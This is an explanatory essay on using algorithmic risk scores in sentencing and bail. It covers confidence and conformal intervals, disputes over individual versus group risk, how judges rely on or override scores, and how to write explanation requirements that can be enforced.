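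The intervals can show when a sample is too small to reveal a problem. If the last row contained only 20 people, 11 of them with new convictions, the share would still be 55%, but the interval would run from 34% to 74%. The court couldn't then tell whether 69% was too high.

These intervals come from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

[θ + z²/2n ± z√(θ(1 − θ)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

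Here θ is the observed share, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required presentence reports with COMPAS scores to warn that the developers had used a national sample and that nobody had validated the instrument for Wisconsin. The warning alerts judges to a possible error but doesn't include its size or direction, which a local calibration table shows.

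### Does a group's rate apply to one person?

A calibration table describes groups, not the one person a judge is sentencing. The *Loomis* court also required a warning that scores rest on group data and cannot identify particular high-risk individuals with certainty. In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke made the much stronger claim that the margins of error for an individual are so large that the results are "virtually meaningless".

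Hart, Michie and Cooke used as one example the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 35% of 116 people had committed another violent act, and Wilson's formula gives an interval of 27% to 44%. The researchers then set the sample size in the formula to 1, to represent a single person, and got 3% to 91%. The same procedure would give the invented defendant a range of 10% to 98%.

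Imrey and Dawid replied that this is a misuse of the formula, where n is the number of people with observed outcomes and θ is the share of them who reoffended. With one person, θ can only be 0 or 1, because that person either reoffends or doesn't. The formula is also inaccurate when n is 1. Suppose a group's true risk is 20% and a researcher observes one member. If that person doesn't reoffend, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 79% and includes the true risk. If the person does reoffend, it runs from 21% to 100% and excludes it. The interval therefore includes the true risk only 80% of the time.

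Their deeper objection is that a risk instrument estimates only *individualized* risk, the rate among people who share the recorded facts. It does not estimate *individual* risk, which may differ from person to person within that group. An interval calculated with a smaller n still describes the group's rate, not a member's own risk.

They show with a thought experiment that ordinary reoffending data can't reveal the second. In one population, everyone has a 60% risk. In another, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the other 40% never will. If two people are drawn at random from either population, there is a 36% chance that both will reoffend, a 48% chance that only one will and a 16% chance that neither will. Larger samples can't distinguish the two populations either if each person contributes a single outcome. Researchers would have to observe the same people repeatedly, as one study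 did by interviewing 132 mentally ill people every week, but courts can't release the same defendant many times to measure how often they reoffend.

Imrey and Dawid also thought the group estimates were more precise than Hart, Michie and Cooke had suggested. Using the steady rise in violence from each VRAG category to the next, they narrowed the intervals and could distinguish five levels of risk instead of three. They took no position on whether courts should use the instruments.

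Hart and Cooke (2013), in *Another Look at the (Im‐)Precision of Individual Risk Estimates*, tried again with a standard regression on 90 adult male sex offenders. Almost all the individual intervals overlapped. Imrey and Dawid argue that the intervals were valid, but for the rate among people with the same score, and that they would narrow with more data. If they are right, the intervals overlapped mainly because the sample was too small.

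*From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (Mossman, 2015) argues that a risk estimate is meant to help someone decide. It replaces the nine VRAG categories with nine jars of pennies, some of them minted in Denver. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, one player would pay about 17 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next penny came from Denver. Each penny was either minted in Denver or not, so its "individual risk" is 0 or 1, but the proportion of Denver pennies in the jar is still the right basis for the bet.

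I think Imrey, Dawid and Mossman are right about the statistics, but the penny example leaves out two things that matter in court. The player knows that the next penny comes from the labeled jar, while a defendant may come from a county that nobody has studied. A person can also reasonably object to getting a longer sentence because of what similar people did, and no interval can resolve that moral objection.

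A presentence report should make clear that the estimate describes a group: "Of 100 people with these recorded facts, we expect about 69 to receive a new conviction within two years. Because our data are limited, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 78." It should not present 58% to 78% as the range of this defendant's own risk.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a probability. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s. It adds a measure of uncertainty to an existing prediction model (*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, 2026), so an agency doesn't need a new risk instrument to use it. The simplest version keeps every outcome whose predicted probability is above a cutoff (*Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I*, 2024).

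*Split* conformal prediction uses separate data to choose the cutoff. To get sets that contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. Take 99 other people with known outcomes and find the probability that the model gave to what each person actually did. If it gave someone a 0.80 chance of a new conviction and they had none, the number is 0.20.
3. Sort the 99 numbers and take the tenth lowest as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.25.
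4. For a new defendant, keep every outcome with a probability of at least 0.25.

The invented defendant has a 0.69 chance of a new conviction and a 0.31 chance of none. Both are above 0.25, so the set contains both outcomes, and neither can be ruled out at the 90% level. The same is true of anyone whose probability of a new conviction is between 0.25 and 0.75.

The guarantee comes from ranking all 100 defendants by the probability the model gives to their true outcome. If the new defendant comes from the same population as the other 99, they are equally likely to take any place in the ranking. They therefore have a 10% chance of being among the ten lowest, and in those cases the set misses the true outcome. The guarantee holds even with a poor model, although a poor model will more often return both outcomes.

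An agency can get more single answers by accepting more errors. For a 70% guarantee, the cutoff would be the 30th lowest number. If that number were 0.45, the defendant's set would contain only "new conviction". Deciding how much certainty a court should demand before it detains someone is a value judgement, like choosing the threshold for "high".

#### An interval that can never be right

Sun and Shen report a 90% conformal interval of 0.44 to 0.78 for their hypothetical defendant. They say such an interval contains "the true outcome" for the stated share of future defendants. But the outcome they are predicting is reoffending, which is either 0 or 1. This interval contains neither value, so it will miss the true outcome whether or not the defendant reoffends.

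Split conformal prediction can produce intervals, but they were designed for quantities such as a change in blood pressure. The method measures how far past predictions were from the actual values and makes the interval wide enough to cover most of those errors. For a prediction of 0.62, the error is 0.38 if the person reoffends and 0.62 if not, so an interval that extends 0.16 up and 0.18 down covers neither outcome. With the 99 people above, the interval would extend 0.75 in each direction, from −0.13 to 1.37. These limits can't be probabilities, but the interval contains both 0 and 1, which is the same answer as the set with both outcomes.

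Perhaps Sun and Shen meant a range for the defendant's underlying probability. Conformal prediction can't guarantee that either, because nobody has observed the underlying probability for anyone in the calibration data. If a correct calculation showed that the method could not rule out either outcome, their sample report should have said so instead of "Confidence: moderate", which sounds considerably more reassuring.

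#### Right on average

The 90% guarantee applies on average across all defendants. If a tenth of the court's defendants are under 25, as the invented defendant is at 24, the sets could be wrong about every one of them and still be right 90% of the time overall. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, using the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

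A guarantee for each particular person would be much better, but earlier work that Barber and colleagues review proved that no useful guarantee of this kind is possible without assumptions about the population. When inputs vary continuously, the data may contain nobody exactly like the defendant, and people who are slightly different might behave differently. Without such assumptions, only predictions too broad to be useful can meet the guarantee.

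Barber and colleagues then tried something weaker, a 95% guarantee for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Requiring 99.5% accuracy overall achieves this, because even if the 0.5% of errors all fell on one tenth of the people, they would affect only 5% of that tenth. This makes the predictions extremely broad, and they proved that no method can do substantially better. An agency can instead choose a few groups in advance, such as defendants under 25, and calibrate separately for each, but it then needs enough people with known outcomes in every group.

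### Conformal sets on real criminal justice data

In *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021) tested the method on 102,555 people who began probation in a large city between 2009 and 2013. They used half the records to train a model and half to test and calibrate it. The model had 17 inputs and predicted one of three outcomes over two years: no arrest, an arrest for a nonviolent crime or an arrest for a violent one. Its predictions of no arrest were wrong 19% of the time, and its predictions of a violent arrest were wrong 69% of the time. The second figure is high partly because they set the model to treat a missed violent offender as up to five times worse than a false alarm.

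They then asked for sets with a 70% guarantee, first across everyone and then separately for each prediction:

| Model's top prediction | Single-outcome sets, calibrated on everyone | Single-outcome sets, calibrated separately |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 84% | 100% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 72% | 51% |
| Violent arrest | 62% | 0% |

The bottom row should worry a court because, with the average guarantee, 62% of the people predicted to be violent got a set that contained only a violent arrest. The model predicted a violent arrest for 8,914 people and was correct for 2,751. Even if all the correct predictions were among the single-outcome sets, fewer than half of those sets would be right, far below the advertised 70%. With separate calibration, nobody in this group got a single-outcome set, which removed the false confidence. Everyone with a prediction of no arrest did get one, so separate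 calibration wasn't simply more cautious.

Berk and Kuchibhotla applied conformal prediction to 300,000 people at arraignment, the hearing at which a court decides whether to release someone before trial. Their model predicted whether each person would be arrested for a violent crime within 21 months. They trained it on white defendants only, to try to make it fairer, and showed the 95% prediction sets for 15 randomly chosen Black defendants. Eight sets contained both outcomes, four contained only an arrest, and three contained only no arrest.

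Their paper describes each single answer as correct with a probability of 0.95, which is more than the method guarantees. A set with both outcomes can't be wrong, so all the errors are among the single answers. If 8 in 15 sets contain both outcomes and 5% of all sets are wrong, about 11% of the single answers are wrong. The error rate could be higher still for the answer "violent arrest". An agency that reports conformal sets should therefore publish how often each kind of set is right.

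These guarantees also depend on new defendants coming from the same population as the calibration data. Berk and Kuchibhotla warn that a change in criminal law or in arraignment policy could break this condition. Moving the instrument to another county could also break it.

### Who bears the cost of uncertainty

An agency could treat uncertain scores differently from others. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of doing so under UK law. One withholds an uncertain prediction, so the judge decides without it. The other shows the prediction with a yellow warning flag.

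They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 at a probability of 0.5. The invented defendant's score of 0.69 has an entropy of 0.89. With an entropy cutoff of 0.88, the judge would see a score of 0.71 but not this one.

The rule may affect some groups more than others, even though it looks neutral. Sargeant and colleagues argue that women and people from racialised communities may get less certain predictions because the training data represents them poorly. More of them would then be sentenced without the model's input. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think a flag is easier to defend, because everyone goes through the same process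 and the judge still sees the prediction. However, a judge who sees a flag on a low-risk score might still impose a harsh sentence.

Sargeant and colleagues base their argument on a hypothetical model and earlier studies, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in court. Withholding a score isn't always a disadvantage. It would spare the invented defendant a "high" label, though they accept that whether this helped would depend on what the judge did without the score.

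Entropy is also a doubtful way to find people on whom the model has little data. It depends only on the probability, so a probability of 0.69 has the same entropy whether the developers studied 200 similar people or 200,000. If a model has almost no data on a group and gives every member the base rate of 10%, their entropy is only 0.47 and none of them is flagged.

A rule based on confidence intervals would identify scores based on little data more reliably, but it could also affect small groups more often. The defendant's interval of 0.58 to 0.78 crosses the threshold for "high". Someone with the same probability from a group with four times as much data would have an interval of about 0.64 to 0.74, which doesn't cross it, so the rule would withhold or flag only the defendant's score. An agency that adopts such a rule should publish how often it applies to each group and collect more outcomes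 where the intervals are widest.

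## Deciding how much weight the score deserves

A judge who has read all four explanations still has to decide how much the score should count. The goal is *calibrated reliance*, which means giving weight to a score where it is likely to be right and departing from it where it is likely to be wrong.

Deciding how much weight a score deserves is different from trusting the instrument as a whole. A judge who trusts an instrument can still rightly set aside one score because the file contains a mistake, and a judge may follow a score without trusting the instrument. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default with a penalty for departing from it, and give the example of a judge who is reluctant to overrule a high-risk assessment.

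Agreement with the score is also a poor measure of reliance, because judges often reach the same answer without seeing it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool. Judges agreed with its recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and in 69.9% when they did not.

Judges may also cite a score to support a decision they would have made anyway. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) drew on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores selectively in pretrial hearings, to justify punitive measures.

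### Measuring reliance

One way to measure reliance on advice is to ask people for a prediction before and after they see it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023) separately count how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer and how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong.

Suppose two judges each read 100 old files and predict who reoffended, then see the instrument's prediction and may change their answer. Each judge's initial predictions match the instrument's on 66 files, of which 50 are right and 16 wrong. On the other 34, either the judge or the instrument is right and the other is wrong.

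| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the instrument was right (20 files) | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |
| Held firm when the instrument was wrong (14 files) | 7 (50%) | 11 (79%) |
| Final answers that match the instrument | 85 | 85 |
| Final answers that are correct | 69 | 77 |

Both judges end up agreeing with the instrument on 85 files, but judge B gets eight more files right than judge A. The instrument was right on 70 files, so judge A would have done slightly better by following it every time.

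Counting right and wrong answers has two weaknesses. It treats missing a reoffender and restricting a harmless person as equally bad. It also gives judges credit for luck. If someone with a true risk of 69% does not reoffend, a judge who ignored the score for no good reason is counted as having overridden it correctly.

Decision theory offers a better measure. Ben-Michael and colleagues add up the errors with a weight:

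loss = reoffenders missed + ℓ × harmless people restricted

Here ℓ is the loss from restricting someone who would not reoffend, divided by the loss from missing a reoffender. For a person whose probability of reoffending is p, leaving them alone has an average loss of p, and ordering intensive supervision has an average loss of ℓ(1 − p). Supervision is therefore the better choice only if p/(1 − p) is greater than ℓ. If "high" is meant to trigger supervision, the invented model's threshold of 0.60 implies that ℓ is 1.5.

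In the invented county's calibration table, 149 of the 450 people received a new conviction, including 55 of the 100 whom the model rated high.

| Policy | Reoffenders missed | Harmless people supervised | Loss if ℓ = 1 | Loss if ℓ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise nobody | 149 | 0 | 149 | 149 |
| Supervise everyone rated high | 94 | 45 | 139 | 161.5 |

If the two errors are equally bad, using the score can reduce the loss from 149 to 139. A judge whose decisions add up to a loss of 146 has achieved 3 points of the possible 10-point reduction, or 30%. Comparing the judge with the best possible user of the score is fairer than comparing the judge with someone who has perfect foresight, because even the best possible user would miss 94 people.

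If ℓ is 1.5, a judge who follows the label does worse than one who ignores the score. Supervision is then worthwhile only for people whose chance of reoffending is above 60%. The model predicts a 69% chance for people it rates high, but only 55% of them reoffend in this county.

### An order for reading the explanations

1. **Check that the model is fit for this court.** Disregard the score if the model predicts the wrong outcome, nobody has tested it on similar people, or the software fails its worked examples.
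2. **Correct the recorded facts** and recompute the score.
3. **Test each entry that is still in dispute.** See whether changing it would change the category.
4. **Read the uncertainty** of the corrected score, including how often similar people reoffend locally.
5. **Record the weight given to the score**, the decision it affected and the reasons.

The invented model mostly passes the first step. It predicts reconviction within two years, which is what the court wants to know, and people with higher scores reoffend more often in this county. But it overestimates risk for people with high scores, so the judge should use the local rates instead of the printed probability.

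At the second step, the defence produces payslips showing that the defendant has a job. The probability falls from 0.69 to 0.57 and the category from high to medium.

The defendant also disputes the recorded breach of supervision. Without it, the probability would be 0.43, which is still medium, so the court doesn't need to resolve the dispute to settle the category. If the judge had tested the breach before correcting the employment entry, the breach would have seemed decisive, because removing it from the original file also lowers the category to medium. The court might then have held a hearing that didn't affect the category.

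The 95% interval around 0.57 runs from 0.45 to 0.69, so the data can't firmly rule out a high rating. The local table is more useful to the judge. In this county, 40% of people rated medium received a new conviction, compared with 33% of everyone in the table. The risk for a defendant near the top of the medium range may be somewhat above 40%, but the score is still only weak evidence that this person is riskier than others before the court.

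The judge's reasons could then read:

> The presentence report rated the defendant as high risk, with a 69% probability of a new conviction within two years. That figure assumed the defendant was unemployed. Payslips show otherwise, and the corrected probability is 57%, which is medium risk. The defendant disputes the recorded breach of supervision. I make no finding on the breach and have disregarded it, because the category is medium either way. In this county, about 40% of people rated medium receive a new conviction, compared with 33% of everyone sentenced. That difference is small, and the estimate is uncertain. I have given the score slight weight in deciding how often the defendant must report to probation. It has not affected the length of the sentence, which reflects the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's previous convictions.

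### When one explanation is missing

The table shows what the judge in the invented case could miss without each of the four explanations.

| Missing explanation | What the judge would see | What the judge would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Global description | An exact breakdown of the 0.69 | Only 55% of people rated high reoffend here |
| Local explanation | A tested model and an interval | The file wrongly lists the defendant as unemployed |
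| Counterfactual explanation | Convictions contribute the most | Removing one conviction leaves the original category unchanged, but removing the breach lowers it |
| Uncertainty statement | A corrected score of 0.57, "medium" | The interval extends well into "high" |

If the Dutch probation service's software had printed a breakdown of each OxRec score, the contributions would have added up to that score even though the formula was wrong.

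A narrow interval can mislead in a similar way. More development data would narrow the interval around the original 0.69, making that figure look more certain even though the correct one is 0.57.

### Predicted risk and deserved punishment

A risk score doesn't measure how serious the crime was or how much the person is to blame for it, and a factor that raises the score can reduce blame. Being 24 adds 0.80 to the invented defendant's log-odds, but many judges see youth as a reason for leniency. A judge may fully accept the prediction and still give a young defendant with a high score a shorter sentence.

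Virginia uses risk assessment to identify people convicted of drug and property offences who could receive an alternative to prison. According to *Judging Risk*, 46% of the offenders who qualified for the assessment in 2016 scored low enough to be eligible for one. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the instrument, but also departed from its recommendations in systematic ways that suggested other aims. They detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

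Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report in their review that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted these departures. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences. Judges were particularly lenient towards young defendants with high scores, which makes sense if they thought young people deserved less punishment. Black defendants, however, received longer sentences. That is much harder to defend, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias may explain it.

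In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, following the instrument consistently led to shorter sentences and less incarceration but slightly more reoffending. Whether that would have been an improvement depends on how a court weighs less punishment against more reoffending, so the number of times Virginia's judges overrode the score can't show whether they used it badly.

Judges seem to mix up risk and seriousness even when the law requires them to consider only risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges deciding bail tended to treat low-risk people as high-risk if the current charge was serious, and were most likely to release high-risk people when the charge was minor. Recording the two judgements separately, as in the model paragraph above, would make this mistake easier to notice.

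Even an accurate prediction doesn't show what would reduce the risk. If a defendant has a 57% chance of reconviction, a longer sentence could lower that chance, leave it unchanged or raise it by making the defendant lose a job. A judge who lengthens a sentence because of a score needs separate evidence that the extra time will reduce the risk.

### What happens when judges see a score

The strongest evidence comes from the Public Safety Assessment trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The researchers randomly decided in which cases the judge would see the tool's recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases:

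| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judges agree with it a little more often but hardly changed how many people got cash bail.

The researchers could not directly check whether the decisions were better, because when a judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment gets around this. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, of whom 750 would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows that number, but it should be about the same in both groups. If judges release 600 of these people without the tool and 620 with it, then the tool must have spared about 20 of them from cash bail.

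In the trial, showing judges the recommendation made no significant difference to the share of people they wrongly released or wrongly required to pay cash bail, whether the outcome measured was missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. It also didn't improve judges' correct overrides, such as giving a signature bond to a harmless person for whom the tool recommended cash bail.

Showing the recommendation only in selected cases would not have helped much. The researchers searched for the best rule for when to show it, using new crimes as the outcome. The rule they found would show it only for people with high scores and a warning for violence, and would have reduced errors by about one percentage point.

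These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. An average of zero can also result from changes that cancel out. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found some signs that the tool made judges more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards men it rated as risky. The trial also tested the tool's bail recommendations, so it can't show whether explanations would help at sentencing.

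Other field evidence is weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found lower rates of incarceration and reoffending where courts used risk tools. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so other changes in the same courts could explain the results.

#### The few judges who beat the algorithm

Averages can also hide differences between judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Bail is a good setting for measuring judges' skill because the law there allows them to consider only the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime.

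The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 people, they compared those 80 with the 80 the algorithm rated least risky. If more of the judge's 80 got into trouble, the judge's overrides had made the decisions worse. The researchers could estimate what detained people would have done because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

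On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for people who were similar on the facts the algorithm could see. They seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

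This part of the evidence is only suggestive, because 10% of the 62 judges sampled is about six people. Still, it supports testing any override by asking whether the judge has relevant information that the model lacks. For the invented defendant, completing drug treatment would pass this test because the model has no input for it, but having several past convictions would not because the score already includes them.

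These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the tool alone made more errors than the judges for some outcomes. Much of the difference may come from how the studies compared tools with judges. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, while judges set it for about 25%. A harsher rule will usually restrict more harmless people, even if it ranks risk equally well. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the algorithm and judges at the same release rate. The two places also had different algorithms and judges, so we can't assume either result would hold in a third court.

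### Tools that people ignore

Judges not using a risk tool is sometimes a bigger problem than judges deferring to it, which legal scholars often worry about. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence of over-reliance in the studies they reviewed, and in Virginia the instrument's influence fell over time.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania. Judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing risk instrument, which they called "useless" and "a waste of time". But after public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed the risk scores and the detailed distributions of reoffending that judges would have seen, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The remaining version mostly encouraged judges to order more information about low- and high-risk defendants. The judges' response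 to it is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a score that came with a good explanation.

It can be just as hard to persuade defence lawyers to use predictions. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did, but they used it so little that the researchers couldn't measure any effect on sentencing.

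Interviews suggested that lawyers resisted the software because of established work habits and doubts about its benefits. Some also distrusted the algorithm because it lacked information they had, even where it predicted better than they did. The software predicted sentences, not reoffending, but defence lawyers could also resist a tool for checking risk scores, and access to the formula won't help defendants if their lawyers never use it.

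### Does it matter which model produced the score?

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice between two similarly accurate models affects real decisions at a selective American university. They trained the models to predict admission and, for each of 19,545 applications, randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, to show admissions officers. The officers did not see the other model's score or any statement of uncertainty.

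The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. Among these, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference to decisions.

However, only about 4% of these applicants got in. The confidence interval includes an increase of roughly one percentage point, which would make admission about a quarter more likely. The experiment rules out officers simply copying the score, but a smaller effect could still matter to many applicants.

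Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether officers ignored the scores or used them but gave little weight to small differences. Ignoring the scores would be a failure of calibrated reliance if the scores were useful, while giving little weight to small differences might be a success. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university described the score as a rough guide for allocating attention. A judge with a short presentence report and a prominent "high" label could react differently.

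### Do explanations help?

Laboratory studies show that people respond to advice but often use it imperfectly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one study in which participants changed their predictions about defendants in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, participants who saw a risk score made more accurate predictions than those who didn't, but they would have done better by copying the algorithm.

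Explanations do not reliably fix this. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

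Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Their 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI system that sometimes gave wrong directions. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. Participants also checked more carefully when more money was at stake.

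This may explain why some explanations should work better than others at sentencing. "The file lists the defendant as unemployed" is easy to check against a payslip, while "Unemployment contributed 0.50 to the log-odds" looks more informative but is much harder for a judge to evaluate. However, neither experiment involved judges, and participants can find the correct answer to a maze before deciding, whereas nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend.

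The closest test with judges is no more encouraging. The eight judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study first misread the counterfactuals and then generally ignored them.

Experienced staff can sometimes spot bad scores without a formal explanation. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a child-welfare hotline, where workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the system had displayed it incorrectly. The workers probably noticed that the score didn't match other information about the family. But Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people monitoring an automated system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. A court therefore can't count on human review to catch the least accurate scores.

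In laboratory work by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which Lee and colleagues describe, seeing a risk assessment also changed how participants weighed risk against other considerations. An explanation that gets a judge to think longer about risk could have the same effect, even if it improves the judge's estimate of that risk. Tests of explanations should therefore measure their effect on the sentences judges impose as well as on judges' predictions.

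### Testing all four explanations with judges

None of the experiments described here gave judges all four explanations, and Sun and Shen did not run such a test for *AI-Assisted Sentencing Modeling Under Explainability Constraints*.

A useful first experiment could use old files with known outcomes, so no defendant could be harmed. Researchers would randomly give each judge either the score alone or the score with all four explanations. They would plant errors in some files, such as a wrong employment entry, a conviction counted twice or a model that overestimates risk in the county the case came from. Judges would first estimate the risk themselves, then see the material and revise their estimate. They would separately choose a sentence and record how the score affected it.

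The main results would be how often judges accept a correct score after a wrong first estimate and how often they reject a wrong score. Explanations that raise the first rate and lower the second would make judges follow scores more often without using them better. A third group could receive only the corrected score and the local reoffending rate, to test whether this shorter statement works as well as the full set of explanations.

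The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose judges who see only the score reject 50% of wrong scores, and judges who also see explanations reject 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need about 170 cases with wrong scores in each group, and more if each judge decides several cases.

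## Writing an explanation requirement that can be enforced

A legislature that wants courts to have all four explanations must make each one a duty that someone can check. The rule must state who supplies the explanation, who receives it and by when, what it must contain, and what counts as failure to comply. Most existing rules leave out several of these.

### A vague clause and a testable one

The EU's GDPR gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract shows how hard this right is to enforce.

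An Austrian phone company turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the assessment properly. The company provided nothing more, and the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done enough. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union was still working out what "meaningful" meant. It compared translations, some of which were closer to "useful" or "relevant", and concluded that the meanings complement each other.

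Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain facts about her equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. The Vienna court handling enforcement saw clear signs that this didn't match the assessment the phone company had used. It asked an expert what CK would need in order to check, and the expert listed:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
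- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value, such as "under 25" in the invented model
- other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list, but ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a concise form that CK could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough by itself. But the national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the invented defendant, that statement could be "If the file had listed you as employed, your category would have been medium."

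A lay reader would learn more from that sentence than from a formula in log-odds. But it would not have settled CK's suspicion, because a company that describes the wrong calculation can also produce counterfactuals from it. The expert's list would have let her check the calculation. A sentencing rule should require both a plain explanation for the defendant and the judge and a set of documents for someone who can do the calculation.

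For the second part, the rule could read, "The defence must be able to recompute the score from the papers served." Anyone with a calculator could test compliance, in the invented defendant's case by checking that the papers give 0.69, without having to decide whether the information was meaningful.

The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them. In *AI-Assisted Sentencing Modeling Under Explainability Constraints*, Sun and Shen describe three ways a court might read this. The court might accept a technical manual with overall performance figures, or it might require an account of each defendant's score, or full disclosure of the weights and training data documentation. A vendor with a secret formula would presumably argue that the manual is enough. When Sun and Shen wrote, no court in the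 EU had ruled on how the Act applies to sentencing.

American credit law is more specific. Lenders must base the reasons they give on the factors they actually scored and can't leave out a principal reason. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. In 2022 the regulator added that lenders can't excuse themselves by saying their technology is too complicated to understand. O'Shaughnessy reports that these rules have made lenders more cautious with algorithms and may lead them to prefer readable models. Critics say the notices rarely help the people who receive them. A specific rule may therefore have much of its effect before anyone reads an explanation, by changing which models institutions are willing to use.

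### Four duties and how to check them

The deadlines below are suggestions. If the defence wants to check the score, courts that sentence on the day they receive the report would need to adjourn or proceed without the score.

| Explanation | Who supplies it, and to whom | When | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global description | The agency, to the public | Before first use and after every change | An item is missing, or the software gets a worked example wrong |
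| Local explanation | The report's author, to both parties and the court | 14 days before sentencing | The recomputed score doesn't match, or an answer has no source |
| Counterfactual explanation | The report's author, to both parties and the court | Three working days after the defence disputes an entry | A disputed entry has no recalculated score |
| Uncertainty statement | The report's author, beside the score | With the report | The local reoffending rate, the number of people behind it or the interval is missing |

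The duty to describe the whole model could read:

> Before using a risk instrument, the agency must publish the outcome and period it predicts, the definition of every input, the formula, the weights and the thresholds. It must also publish the results of testing the instrument on people sentenced in this jurisdiction in the past five years, including calibration and error rates by group. It must publish ten worked examples and run them through its live software every month.

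The worked examples cost almost nothing and would have revealed the OxRec errors, but the local test is expensive. If it costs $100,000 and remains valid for five years, an agency that scores 10,000 people in that time pays $10 per person, while a county that scores 450 pays $222. Small counties with similar defendants could share a test, and the description should then name those counties. An agency that can't afford to test whether its instrument works locally should not send the scores to judges.

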